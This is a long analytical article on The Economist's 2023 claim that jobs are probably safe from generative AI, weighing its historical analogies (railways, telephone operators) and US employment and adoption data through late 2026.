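# Callum Williams's 2023 argument that jobs are probably safe from generative AI

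## The 2023 articles, their author and what they claimed

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, which introduced generative AI to a mass public and revived an old worry about technological unemployment, meaning lasting joblessness caused by machines doing work people used to do. *Your job is (probably) safe from artificial intelligence* (2023), published on 7 May in The Economist, a British weekly, argued that predictions of an imminent economic revolution were overstated. *Generative AI is not yet killing jobs* (2023), a shorter piece in the same magazine, looked for damage in American employment figures and found little sign of any.

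Callum Williams, the magazine's senior economics writer, has been a leading advocate of this view. According to his publisher, Hachette Book Group, he joined the magazine in 2014, and his subjects include the labour market, political economy and housing. His book *The Classical School* (2020) tells the early history of economics through the lives of 20 thinkers.

### Who wrote them

The Economist does not sign its articles, so no byline ties Williams to either of these, and the evidence that he wrote them is circumstantial. He handled the question of economic disruption at work in *How worrying is generative AI?*, an episode of the magazine's science podcast Babbage from almost six months after ChatGPT's launch, about the time of the May article. But two colleagues on the same episode, Abby Bertics and Arjun Ramani, also covered AI, so the subject was not his alone. The May article has a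 San Francisco dateline, which fits Williams, who has since talked about his impressions of Silicon Valley, but would also fit many other journalists.

Williams's own remarks come closest to settling whether he wrote the articles, though he named none of them. In March 2025, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, Hsu asked whether AI and jobs was one of his focuses, and Williams answered that he had written about it. A little later he said that what "I've written", which he corrected to "we've written", had "definitely been on the more bearish side of things", meaning doubtful about how fast AI would change the economy.

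Williams wrote about AI and jobs for The Economist, and his writing tended toward the same view as the May article. It has not been proven that he wrote that article, alone or with others, so its claims are best credited to the magazine. He has made narrower claims under his own name. On Manifold he called AI "completely amazing" and said he used it all the time, but he saw no effect yet on jobs or productivity growth. He thought the idea that AI by itself could undo decades of economic stagnation was "just completely wrong".

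### The forecasts they answered

The oldest of the forecasts dates from 2013, when Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American jobs were vulnerable to automation. Later accounts of that estimate differ. Benanav (2023), in *The revolution will not be brought to you by ChatGPT*, presented it as a claim that the jobs would disappear within one to two decades. The Oxford Internet Institute, in *This new generation of artificial intelligence will not be an automated technology* (2023), described the jobs as "at risk", which is a weaker claim, since a job at risk can survive. The Economist wrote that automation "could wipe out" the jobs over "the subsequent decade or so". If the window is two decades, the forecast runs until 2033, so low unemployment in 2023 made it look doubtful but did not refute it.

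The newer forecasts measured exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. Suppose a foreign-language teacher's job consists of ten tasks of equal length. A chatbot could perhaps help with four of them: writing exercises, correcting translations, drafting reports to parents and explaining the subjunctive. It could not do the other six, which include keeping order in the classroom. The teacher's exposure is then 40% whether the school spends the saved hours on conversation practice, hires fewer teachers or ignores the chatbot, so the figure does not show whether the job will disappear.

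Both articles cite an estimate by Tyna Eloundou of OpenAI and colleagues that around 80% of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The share of all tasks affected could be much smaller than 80%. If each of those workers had exactly a tenth of their tasks affected, and everybody else had none, the total would be 8% of the country's tasks. The real total would be higher, because a tenth was the minimum, but the models would not necessarily take over the tasks they affect.

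Edward Felten of Princeton University and colleagues ranked occupations by their exposure to AI. Legal services, accountancy and travel agencies ranked at or near the top, according to The Economist, and 14 of the 20 most exposed occupations were kinds of teaching. Such a ranking shows which workers AI is likely to affect first but not how much it will affect them, since some occupation would top the list even if AI changed very little.

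### The argument of May 2023

The Economist set out to show that these forecasts did not add up to mass unemployment. Reduced to its steps, the reasoning runs like this:

1. A single technology hardly ever transforms an economy by itself. The magazine's model was America's railways, which the economic historian Robert Fogel found to have mattered far less than people assumed.
2. Economists have made gloomy predictions before, about outsourcing and then about robots, and employment in rich countries went on to reach record levels.
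3. Read pessimistically, the new exposure estimates imply the loss of about 15% of American jobs, and unemployment would surely jump if that happened quickly.
4. It will not happen quickly, because workplaces adopt technology slowly. Telephone operators outlasted the invention of automatic switching by decades.
5. Many of the exposed jobs are in heavily regulated fields, often unionised or state-run, where governments and unions will slow things down further.
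6. The delay gives the economy time to create new kinds of work. David Autor of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and colleagues found that about 60% of the jobs in America did not exist in 1940.
7. Construction, farming, hospitality and medical care depend on hands or on human contact, and a language model can do little to make them more productive.

Conclusion: AI's effects on employment will be modest, and so will its effects on productivity.

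The Economist calculated the 15% in the third step itself, applying two rules to Eloundou's estimates. The first counted a job as lost if AI automated more than half of its tasks, and the second reduced the number of workers in proportion to the share of all tasks automated. Both gave about 15%, close to the unemployment rate that America briefly reached at the worst of the pandemic in 2020. The Economist disputed how quickly this would happen, but not that AI might be able to do this much.

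The argument therefore depends mostly on steps four to six, which are not equally strong. Slow change only delays job losses. For jobs to be safe, new work has to appear at least as fast as old work disappears, and the evidence for this is that it always has in the past. The fifth step applies to teachers and police officers, but much less to accountants and travel agents, who ranked near the top of Felten's list and mostly work for private firms with strong reasons to cut costs. To support this step, the magazine also cited Italy's ban on ChatGPT as a sign of how worried governments were about jobs, which is odd because Italy had blocked it over privacy.

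The Economist said only that jobs were "probably" safe. It granted that nobody can predict AI with certainty, that runaway growth was "not impossible" and that AI would need less than 90 years to sweep through the labour market. It also reported two early warnings. Shares in Chegg, a homework-help company, had halved after the firm admitted that ChatGPT was hurting its growth in new customers, and IBM's chief executive expected to pause hiring for roles that AI could fill. The article attaches no percentage or date to "probably", so it is hard to say what would have proved it wrong. A few years of low unemployment fit the argument, but so would a slow decline in office work over thirty years.

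The title also claims more than the reasoning supports, because "your job" is a single job and the evidence is about whole economies. A translator can lose her livelihood in a year when the employment rate, the share of working-age people who have a job, reaches a record high.

The wording also differs between versions. In the copy dated May, the magazine doubts that any single technology "has ever noticeably changed the economy". The Economist's text as reprinted by The Nightly, an Australian news site, has "radically" instead of "noticeably", which makes the claim much easier to defend.

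The shorter article, headed "Boy cries wolf", made a smaller claim. The Economist mocked economists for preferring predictions about automation to tests of them, and offered its own test, the share of employed Americans in white-collar occupations, which had risen by half a percentage point in a year. Unlike the forecast in the May article, this was a measurement that anyone could repeat. The magazine acknowledged that the effect might come later, since few firms yet used the tools at scale. It also thought AI might destroy only a small number of roles, or even add some, and cited a survey by the recruitment firm Experis in which more than half of British employers expected AI to be good for their headcount over the next two years. It promised an update every few months.

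### The evidence from financial markets

The Economist also argued from market prices. Shares in companies involved in AI had done worse than the world average over the previous year, though they had lately risen. Long-term interest rates had fallen since the excitement about AI began. The magazine took the interest-rate argument from Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who reason that people who expect to be much richer soon have less need to save and more wish to borrow. Lenders can then charge more, so inflation-adjusted rates should rise well before the riches arrive. Analysts at Goldman Sachs had estimated that generative AI might at best add $430bn a year to the world's business-software revenues, or about $400 for each of 1.1bn office workers. Even if all of that became profit in America, pre-tax corporate profits there would rise from 12% of GDP to 14%, no higher than in mid-2021.

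The share-price clue held up worst. In March 2025 Hsu told Williams on Manifold that the seven giant American technology companies were in a bubble, and they discussed whether AI could ever earn enough to justify the valuations. Anyone who had relied on share prices in 2023 would by then have had to draw the opposite conclusion from them. The profit estimate had a narrower flaw, because it counted software sales but left out the companies that sell the hardware, although the same article noted that data-centre revenue was soaring at the chip designer Nvidia. In 2025 Williams cited planned spending on AI of roughly a trillion dollars over four to five years, and wondered what trillion-dollar problem it was meant to solve.

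Interest rates have fit the magazine's argument better. The Mercatus Center's interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026) covered, among other topics, why Silicon Valley's hopes for growth were still not showing up in rates. It is less clear what their absence means. Chow and colleagues had offered two explanations for low rates, that transformative AI is decades off or that markets are badly underestimating it, and The Economist reported only the first. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) questioned the link between growth and rates itself, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) describe policymakers at the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, as still debating how AI affects the level of rates. In any case, the test is meant to detect expectations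 of explosive growth or human extinction. AI could put a great many clerks out of work without causing either, and long-term rates might hardly move.

### The response in 2023

Published replies to the May article itself are scarce. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a long weekly newsletter on AI, gave the jobs section of *AI #12* that month to the Hollywood writers' strike and did not discuss the article there. He was no more pessimistic than the magazine about pay in the jobs that remained, which he did not expect job losses to wipe out. On 30 May a contributor to the forum LessWrong attacked some of the same forecasts in *Why job displacement predictions are wrong*, because they did not explain how language models differ from human intelligence. The same objection applies to an argument from railways and telephone exchanges, which does not explain the difference either.

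One reason for the quiet may be that the article was not especially contrarian among people who study labour markets. Benanav had made a similar case in the New Statesman a month earlier, under the line that robots never took your job and neither will chatbots. Cross (2023), writing for the Macdonald-Laurier Institute, a Canadian think-tank, argued from record employment rates, as The Economist had. Frey and Osborne still expected automation but did not claim that ChatGPT proved them right. Their comment for the University of Oxford was titled *Jobs will be automated, but not because of the latest Generative AI*. In the annual employment report of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, *Artificial intelligence and jobs* (Green, 2023) reviewed the research and summed up the findings in its subtitle, "No signs of slowing labour demand (yet)", with a hedge much like the magazine's.

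## The argument from history: automation removes jobs slowly

### Railways

In the 1960s Robert Fogel asked how much poorer America would have been in 1890 without its railways. He compared them with the transport people would otherwise have used, such as canals, and found the difference small. As The Economist retold it, if nobody had invented the railway, America would have reached its January 1st 1890 level of income per person by March 31st, three months later. Fogel's estimate challenged the view, held by many people, that trains had turned a farming country into an industrial power.

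The result depends on canals having been nearly as good as trains. The alternative to AI is usually a person at a desk, so the gain depends on how much cheaper the software is. Steve Hsu, who builds AI for call centres and interviewed Williams on Manifold in March 2025, put the software's cost at less than a tenth of a human agent's hourly rate. He had a product to sell, but if he was even roughly right, the gain from railways is a poor guide to the gain from AI in call centres.

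Fogel also measured income, not employment. Railways could have left national income almost unchanged and still put every bargeman out of work.

In a passage quoted by The Economist, he wrote that he was trying only to show that the evidence for railways being decisive was thinner than people supposed, not to refute that view. The magazine went further and found it hard to argue that any single new technology had ever radically changed an economy by itself. That fits a little awkwardly with the productivity booms that the same article describes after electricity and the personal computer, though both booms came late.

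### The telephone exchange

The Economist took its main evidence about jobs, and its timescale, from the history of telephones. Operators once connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The magazine dated the invention of automatic switching to 1892 and the first fully automated office of the Bell System, America's dominant telephone network, to 1921. The occupation mostly survived until the 1980s.

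Those dates are accurate to within a few years. *Goodbye, Operator* (Price, 2019) describes the first automatic exchange opening in La Porte, Indiana, in November 1892. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) date the invention to 1889. They found that AT&T, Bell's parent company, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators, on an island off California, in June 1978.

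Sources disagree about when the number of operators peaked. The Economist put the peak at around 350,000 in the middle of the century. Price's figures are similar, rising from 178,000 in 1920 to about 342,000 at mid-century, then falling to fewer than 250,000 in 1960 and 40,000 in 1984. *Telephone Operators*, on the engineering-history site ETHW, gives more than 350,000 at AT&T in the late 1940s. But the Chattanooga Times Free Press' *Remember When, Chattanooga?* cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics for a peak of about 420,000 in the 1970s. The counts may cover different groups of operators. According to the Conversable Economist (2020), the telephone companies had 342,000 operators in 1950, and about a million more worked private switchboards in hotels, factories and offices. Mid-century is the better-supported date for the telephone companies, and on any of these counts the number kept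 rising for decades after Bell began to automate.

The number of telephone operators rose because Americans were making far more calls. Within any one city, though, the change was abrupt. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, collected the dates on which hundreds of cities switched to dial. A telephone company usually needed two or three years to prepare, but the switch itself took a few minutes, and the number of women aged 16 to 25 working as operators in the city immediately fell by 50% to 80%. The national decline was slow because AT&T converted one exchange at a time, whereas a software company can release a new model to every city on the same day.

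Not all of AT&T's reasons for waiting apply to AI. Besides connecting calls, operators tracked their length for billing, helped callers who were lost and dealt with emergencies, so replacing them meant changing much of the business. Customers needed new telephones, new directories and lessons in dialling. The numbering also had to change, because callers had been asking for exchanges by name, so AT&T printed letters on the dial. In small towns the machines were not worth their cost for decades. Price adds that Bell's managers saw the telephone as a personal service, with operators taking messages and making wake-up calls, and that a steep rise in wages after the first world war did most to change their minds.

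### Why workplaces are slow

In 2023 The Economist attributed the delay largely to government. Drawing on an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, it argued that state-dominated industries face little competition, that governments may prefer high employment to efficiency, and that unions are good at preventing job losses. Drivers on London's publicly run Underground earned nearly twice the national median, although technology that could at least partly replace them had existed for decades. In San Francisco, police officers still directed rush-hour traffic.

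The telephone exchange does not fit this explanation well. AT&T was a private company, and Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation, if anything, encouraged it to automate, because it could use spending on equipment to justify higher prices. Regulators did have to approve those prices, and AT&T's executives had to defend the job losses before Congress, but the main obstacles were inside the business.

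Williams and Hsu discussed an obstacle of that kind on Manifold. Suppose a vendor offers a call centre software that would replace 80% of its staff. The company would save money, but the manager approving the purchase would lose most of his department, and could lose his job if the software failed. Williams recognised this as a principal-agent problem, in which the decision-maker's interests differ from those of his company. An executive at a food-delivery firm had told Hsu that his counterpart at an older company would take the meeting, because his finance chief had read about AI in The Economist and wanted savings, but would then stall until he could retire.

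Williams tentatively added that American firms are much larger than when tractors were spreading, and that more people have a say in their decisions. New companies could build around AI from the start, but Americans create fewer of them than they did in the 1960s and 1970s.

This explains delay in private offices, where much of the exposed work is, better than regulation does. But it rests largely on the experience of one vendor who had slow sales to explain, and it suggests a delay of years. Hsu himself expected AI to take food orders everywhere after "at least a few years". Managers can put off a salesman for a long time, but they will find it harder to resist a chief executive who has decided to cut costs or to ignore a competitor that has already cut them.

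### The 15% scenario at three speeds

The Economist estimates that AI might eliminate about 15% of American jobs, or 24m out of roughly 160m. American employers already lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7m workers in a typical month. How much AI would add to that monthly figure depends on how slowly the jobs disappear.

| Time taken | Share of all jobs lost each year | Jobs lost each month | As a share of normal monthly layoffs |
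|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5% | 667,000 | 39% |
| 10 years | 1.5% | 200,000 | 12% |
| 40 years | 0.4% | 50,000 | 3% |

The total job loss is the same in each row. Spread over 40 years, it would be hard to find in the statistics, but over three years it would resemble a severe recession that did not end. The reassuring conclusion of 2023 therefore depends almost entirely on how quickly the jobs disappear.

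The comparison makes the fast scenarios look milder than they are, because most of the 1.7m people find other work, while the 15% is a net loss. *AI is going to kill all the jobs*, from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think-tank in London, has the same problem. It agrees that speed is what matters, but relies on a rule of thumb that the economy destroys about 10% of its jobs every year and creates another 10%, which makes even 5% a year look manageable. But ordinary turnover does little harm only because the economy creates about as many jobs as it destroys, and the worry about AI is that this might stop being true.

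Layoffs may also understate the jobs lost to automation. AT&T's records show turnover among operators of up to 40% a year. A company with that much turnover can shrink its workforce quickly by not replacing people who leave, so the loss falls on those it would otherwise have hired.

### Where new jobs come from

The Economist expected new kinds of work to replace jobs lost to automation, citing research by David Autor and colleagues. They found that roughly 60% of employment in 2018 was in occupations introduced since 1940, according to the IWB Blog, which covers technology and work. The magazine's examples were fingernail technicians, added to the census list in 2000, and solar photovoltaic electricians.

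Sixty percentage points over 78 years is an average of about 0.8 a year. That is twice the rate of loss in the 40-year version of the 15% scenario, about half the rate in the ten-year version and less than a sixth of the rate in the three-year one. The comparison is crude, because displaced workers can also move into old occupations, and cheaper goods and services might speed up the creation of new ones. Still, the process Autor found took longer than a working lifetime, so his finding is most reassuring about the 40-year version, which is already the least worrying.

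The kind of work changed too. Until 1980 much of it was in factories and offices, in the middle of the pay scale. It then shifted towards highly skilled professional jobs and poorly paid services, such as food and personal care. A bookkeeper who loses her job may find that the new occupations either require skills she lacks or pay less than her old one.

### How quickly firms are adopting AI

Williams's evidence that AI was spreading slowly came from the Census Bureau, which surveys American businesses every two weeks. He said on Manifold that the share using AI had gone from 4-5% in September 2023 to about 7%, or perhaps 12-13% if larger firms counted for more. The slow pace surprised even him, and he said people had kept promising since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 that adoption would take off the following year.

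AI adoption sped up soon afterwards. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, calculates that the Census Bureau's figure grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. Between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026).

The rise from 7% to nearly 20% overstates the growth in AI use. As the Federal Reserve (2026) points out, the Census Bureau widened its question in November 2025 from whether firms used AI to produce goods or services to whether they use it in any business function. A bakery that uses a chatbot only to write its advertisements can now answer yes. But the 68% growth came before the new wording, and it is enough to show that Williams was speaking near the end of the slow period.

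AI use has also spread more widely across firms than within them. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that the 18% of firms using AI around the turn of the year accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, the share reached 50-60%. But the paper also reports that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Firms expected adoption to reach 22% within six months, and by early May it was still slightly below that.

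Williams compared AI with websites, which did not reach half of American businesses until some time in the 2000s. AI's spread to nearly a fifth of firms within three and a half years of ChatGPT's launch is not slow by comparison. Workers have adopted it faster than their employers, and Allen reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work. These surveys weaken the premise that offices will hold AI back for decades, but they do not measure displacement, meaning workers who lose their jobs, or are not hired, because a technology does the work.

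### Cheap software, horses and the women at the switchboard

Manufacturers benefited from electricity only after reorganising their factories around it, whereas a language model runs on computers that offices already own. Williams accepted this difference, telling Hsu that a GPT model did not seem to need "that many changes" to adopt, compared with a tractor or electric power. He answered that firms themselves have become more complicated. The Economist had also conceded in 2023 that AI would spread faster than automatic switching.

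Some technologies have spread quickly, but the magazine left them out. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers adopted rapidly wherever it suited local conditions, and vaccines and antibiotics, which spread fast in the middle of the 20th century. Users could adopt all of these without changing much else. Some uses of AI are similar, while others would require redesigning a whole business. Hsu's call centres have features of both. He could connect his software where the agent's headset used to be, but the companies' other systems were antiquated and their managers were wary.

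Wassily Leontief, a Nobel prizewinner in economics, raised a gloomier objection by comparing workers with horses. Horses kept their place on farms through a long series of inventions, until tractors made them unnecessary. Economists usually reply that this is the lump of labour fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work. Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, and they spend their wages on things that other people make.

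The reply works as long as people can do something better or more cheaply than machines. So far they always have, but past machines each took over a limited range of tasks. In the newsletter Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias complained that economists lean too heavily on the 250 years since the Industrial Revolution, while his opponents in the debate expected AI to displace jobs at the gradual pace at which work normally changes. Price cites research by Manuelli and Seshadri which found that the tractor displaced the horse mainly because farm wages doubled in the 1940s, decades after the tractor was invented. This offers some support for gradualism because it shows that prices can delay replacement for a long time, though they did not prevent it in the horses' case.

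The best evidence on what happens to workers whose jobs are automated is the 2024 study of telephone operators by Feigenbaum and Gross. They used family trees from a genealogy website to follow some 27,000 operators from one census to the next, because most women changed their names when they married and were otherwise difficult to trace. They compared these operators with similar working women in the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not yet switched to dial. Ten years later, operators whose exchanges had been automated were less likely to be working, and those who did work were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations.

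Younger women fared much better. In the cities that automated, later cohorts were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, because growth in secretarial work and food service made up for the lost switchboard jobs. Much of the secretarial growth came in industries that had not previously employed secretaries, which supports The Economist's belief that economies create new kinds of work. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and in places that the Depression had hit hard.

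The magazine's favourite example does show an economy recovering from automation, but the recovery came too late for many of the women who had lost their jobs. "Your job is (probably) safe" would have been bad advice to an operator in 1920. The case is also hard to apply to AI. Operators were only about 2% of America's female workforce, and the next generation could become typists and secretaries instead. Generative AI can do parts of many kinds of office work at once, including typing and secretarial work.

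### Engels' pause and the safety-net

On 14 May 2026, three years after the original article, The Economist returned to the argument from history in *The jobs apocalypse*, also unsigned. It argued that mass unemployment caused by AI would be unprecedented, because new technologies have never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long. It cited Robert Gordon of Northwestern University, who found that since 1300 income per person in the world's most advanced economy had never grown by more than about 2.5% a year. The magazine inferred that job destruction must have been slow as well. That does not quite follow, since Feigenbaum and Gross found that dial telephones eliminated most local operators' jobs but did little for productivity.

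Most of the article dealt with the hardest case for optimists, Britain's Industrial Revolution. Between 1790 and 1840 the economy grew while inflation-adjusted wages barely moved, a period known as "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described Manchester's slums in the 1840s. People in Silicon Valley often cite the pause as a preview of AI, but the article argued that this comparison is mistaken. The number of Britons in work rose from 4.5m in 1760 to 12m in 1860, and the mix of occupations changed little until the 1850s. Wages had grown no faster in the half-century before the pause. Steam power was also still rare in 1830, when Britain used about 160,000 horsepower, equivalent to 1,000 modern cars.

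The Economist blamed politicians for the hardship. War and tariffs on imported grain had made food expensive, and wages look much better when measured against the prices of what Britain produced than against the prices of what workers bought. This is a reasonable defence of the factory owners, who could pay only out of what they sold. But workers had to live on what their wages would buy, and the stagnation lasted fifty years, longer than most careers. The defence of the machines also depends on how slowly they arrived. If steam did little harm because there was so little of it, the episode offers no reassurance about a technology that spreads quickly.

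The magazine warned that advances in AI could make current data obsolete, and that something unprecedented could still happen. The leader in the same issue, which gives The Economist's own opinion, called for preparation. According to the summary of its audio version, The Economist's *Preparing for the AI jobs apocalypse* (2026), AI is "not yet destroying many jobs", but is improving so fast that governments must prepare a safety-net. The May 2023 article had not proposed any such measure.

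## The argument from employment figures: office work and overall unemployment

The other half of The Economist's case was that no harm had appeared in the employment figures, either during the scare about robots in the 2010s or in the first months after ChatGPT. The history of technology can only suggest how AI will affect jobs, but statisticians publish new employment figures every month, so anyone can check whether this claim still holds.

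### Record employment and the most automated countries

In May 2023 the magazine pointed out that average unemployment in rich countries had roughly halved in a decade and that the employment rate had reached a record. The record employment rate is better evidence than the fall in unemployment. The decade began while rich countries were still recovering from the financial crisis of 2007-09, so unemployment would probably have fallen a lot whatever effect robots had. Unemployment can also fall because people give up looking for work, whereas the employment rate counts them as not working. But few firms were using generative AI at scale by 2023, so both figures are better evidence about the earlier forecasts than about the new ones.

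*Boy cries wolf* (2023), the shorter of The Economist's articles from that year, also observes that Japan, Singapore and South Korea, which are among the heaviest users of automation, have some of the lowest unemployment rates in the world. This refutes the claim that heavy automation always brings mass unemployment, but it does not show that automation is harmless. A Japanese factory that cannot find young workers has a good reason to buy robots, so a labour shortage could explain both the automation and the low unemployment. Trade also complicates the comparison. If robots let a Korean carmaker undersell a less automated rival abroad, the resulting job losses occur in the rival's country. Singapore can also limit unemployment in a downturn by admitting fewer foreign workers.

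A better test is to follow the same places over time and compare those that automated early with those that automated late, as Feigenbaum and Gross did with telephone exchanges. They found harm to the operators that would not have shown up in a national unemployment rate.

### The white-collar share

The Economist calculated the white-collar share by dividing the number of Americans in white-collar jobs, such as back-office support, financial operations and copywriting, by the number of all employed Americans. It chose these jobs because people thought them especially vulnerable to generative AI. If AI were eliminating office jobs faster than other jobs, the share would fall. In 2023 it rose by half a percentage point, equivalent to about 800,000 people in a workforce of 160m.

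A rough calculation shows what losses this measure could detect. Suppose that 60 of every 100 workers have white-collar jobs, AI eliminates 15% of all jobs, all of them white-collar, and the displaced workers find no other work. If that takes three years, five jobs in every 100 disappear in the first year, leaving 55 office workers out of 95, and the share drops from 60% to 57.9%. If it takes ten years, the share drops by about 0.6 points in the first year, roughly as much as it rose in 2023 for other reasons. If it takes 40 years, the first-year drop is 0.15 points, too small to notice. The measure would therefore detect a sudden collapse much better than a gradual decline, which the magazine's own reading of history suggests is more likely.

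The white-collar share can also change when office employment does not. If ten waiters out of those 100 workers lose their jobs, the share rises from 60% to 67%. The Economist acknowledged that this had happened in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic closed restaurants and hotels, and that the share had fallen again as they recovered. In 2023 it was still below its pandemic level. Measured by this share, office work declined between 2020 and 2023 but grew between 2022 and 2023. The share can also rise while offices hire fewer people, if other employers cut back more.

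Hiring in health care can also hide a fall in office work. An ageing country that hires more nurses can have a rising white-collar share even if its insurers are cutting office staff. By 2026 the magazine was counting management, professional, sales and office roles as white-collar, and it sorted them into four groups, one of which was care workers. According to *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026), employers added an average of 67,000 jobs a month in the year before November 2026, of which 30,000 were in health care.

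The Economist returned to the measure in May 2025 in *Why AI hasn't taken your job*. It again found "no evidence of an AI hit", and reported that the share had risen "very slightly" over the past year. That was good evidence against a collapse but much weaker evidence that AI had had no effect, since a very slight rise could easily hide some displacement in one kind of office and growth in another.

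### The dispute over the January 2026 article

The Economist made a more confident claim in *Why AI won't wipe out white-collar jobs* (2026), published online in late January. The article is unsigned, and nothing connects it to Williams in particular. The magazine argued that most professional jobs are bundles of tasks, and that computers made workers more valuable by automating the routine tasks and leaving more time for analysis and judgment. It argued that AI would do the same, because a system that handles 95% of a task well is not good enough if the other 5% contains the difficult cases. It cited data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, showing that only about 4% of occupations used AI for three-quarters or more of their tasks.

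That last figure describes how people were using AI at the time, and both AI and its uses were changing fast. The same article cited estimates from METR, a research group, that AI could write software by itself for five hours and that this time was doubling about every seven months. On that trend, it would have reached about 14 hours by December 2026. The Economist accepted that AI might soon fully automate some jobs, those with few unusual cases and little discretion.

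The magazine now counted jobs as well as shares of employment. America had added roughly 3m white-collar jobs since late 2022, while blue-collar employment was flat. There were 7% more software developers, 10% more radiologists and 21% more paralegals. Routine back-office work had shrunk, with 13% fewer insurance-claims clerks and 20% fewer secretaries and administrative assistants. Clerical work had been declining for decades, from 18% of American workers in the 1980s to 10%, so AI cannot fully explain those losses.

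A subscriber who doubted the figure for paralegals checked it against annual official data and published the results, which showed a fall of 2.6% between 2022 and 2025. The Economist told the subscriber that it had used six-month moving averages of monthly household-survey records, which the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think-tank, prepares for researchers. Both calculations may be correct, but paralegals are a small occupation, so a household survey includes few of them in any month, and a handful of answers can change the estimate considerably. In September 2026 the magazine reported a rise of 11% for a different period, 2023 to 2025. Because these estimates vary so much, paralegals are poor evidence for either side.

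The subscriber also complained that the magazine had chosen occupations that favoured its argument. Employment of project-management specialists had grown by about 30%, but the broader business and financial category was more than ten times as large and had grown by less than 10%. Statisticians added the project-management category only in 2018, so some of its growth may have come from people whose jobs were previously classified under another name. The complaint is fair but incomplete, because The Economist also reported the shrinking occupations, and employment in its wider sample of more than 100 large white-collar occupations had grown by only 4%.

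The most important disagreement was about what to compare the growth with. The Economist compared office work with blue-collar work, which had not grown at all, while the subscriber compared it with office work's own earlier growth. Employment in computing and mathematical occupations rose by 9.8% between 2022 and 2025, compared with 20.5% between 2016 and 2019, and the subscriber found a similar slowdown in every category examined. AI could have caused the slowdown by reducing hiring, but it could also have been an after-effect of the pandemic hiring spree, as the subscriber conceded, or part of a general slowdown that affected offices less than factories and building sites.

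The Economist originally wrote that office and administrative workers earned 17% more than in late 2022 after inflation. On 27 January it corrected this, explaining that 17% was the increase before inflation and that the real increase was 9%. *AI job wipe-out warnings could be wrong*, the version reprinted by The Nightly, still gives 17% as the real increase. Even 9% may overstate how much individual workers' pay rose. If the secretaries who lost their jobs were paid less than those who stayed, average pay would have risen even if nobody got a raise.

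In September 2026 The Economist went further and estimated that AI had created about 1m jobs, against about 200,000 lay-offs attributed to it. The two numbers are hard to compare. The lay-off count misses jobs that disappear because companies stop hiring, but it may also include cuts that some bosses blame on AI and would have made anyway. Estimating how many jobs AI created requires assuming how many of them would have existed without it. An electrician who wires a data centre, for example, might otherwise have wired a hospital. Even at face value, a net gain of 800,000 jobs is only about 0.5% of American employment, so modest errors in either number could erase it.

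### Unemployment in late 2026

Overall employment figures have mostly remained as reassuring as they were in 2023. In May 2026 The Economist reported that employment rates in the OECD kept breaking records and that unemployment there was 5%. In America, unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. That is far below the 10-20% that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned AI could cause.

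American unemployment fell over the year because the labour force shrank by a million. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000, but the number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000. The share of Americans aged 16 and over with a job fell from 59.6% to 59.3%, although it has hardly changed since January 2026. This measure includes pensioners, so an ageing population lowers it even when work is plentiful.

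Hiring has been weak as well. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, though forecasters had expected them to add 90,000. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the shortfall to high interest rates and inflation. One month's figure deserves little weight, because the bureau had just revised its estimate for September from 60,000 new jobs to 3,000. The economist Dean Baker, quoted in Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), preferred the three-month average of 47,000. He said that was enough, by most estimates, to stop unemployment from rising when net immigration is near zero.

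Low immigration therefore makes America's unemployment rate a less sensitive test of AI than it was in 2023, because when few new workers are arriving, employers can hire far fewer people without raising unemployment much. Unemployment among graduates aged 25 and over is a more direct check on office work, since they do much of it. Their rate fell from 2.9% to 2.4% over the year, while the rate for people who had finished high school but not gone to college fell from 4.4% to 3.8%. Experienced graduates were evidently not losing their jobs in large numbers and failing to find others. The figures exclude workers under 25, the group in which other researchers have looked for the first signs of damage.

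### The warning signs of May 2026

In May 2026 The Economist described how mass unemployment caused by AI would begin. Productivity would rise sharply while real wages stayed weak, so income per person in America would grow by more than 2.5% a year and corporate profits would jump. Many industries would suffer big job losses, and the disruption would show up in a recession. By early December, wages and profits matched the description and growth was approaching 2.5%, but there was no sign of broad job losses or a recession.

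**Income per person.** America's economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026). The rates published by the St. Louis Fed (2026) average 2.3% over the four quarters ending then. The adult population grew by about 0.4%, so growth per person was roughly 1.9%, below the threshold. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) gave a running estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter. If that is right, growth per person for 2026 will be about 2.5%, above the threshold, partly because the calculation will no longer include the final quarter of 2025, when the economy grew at a rate of 0.2%.

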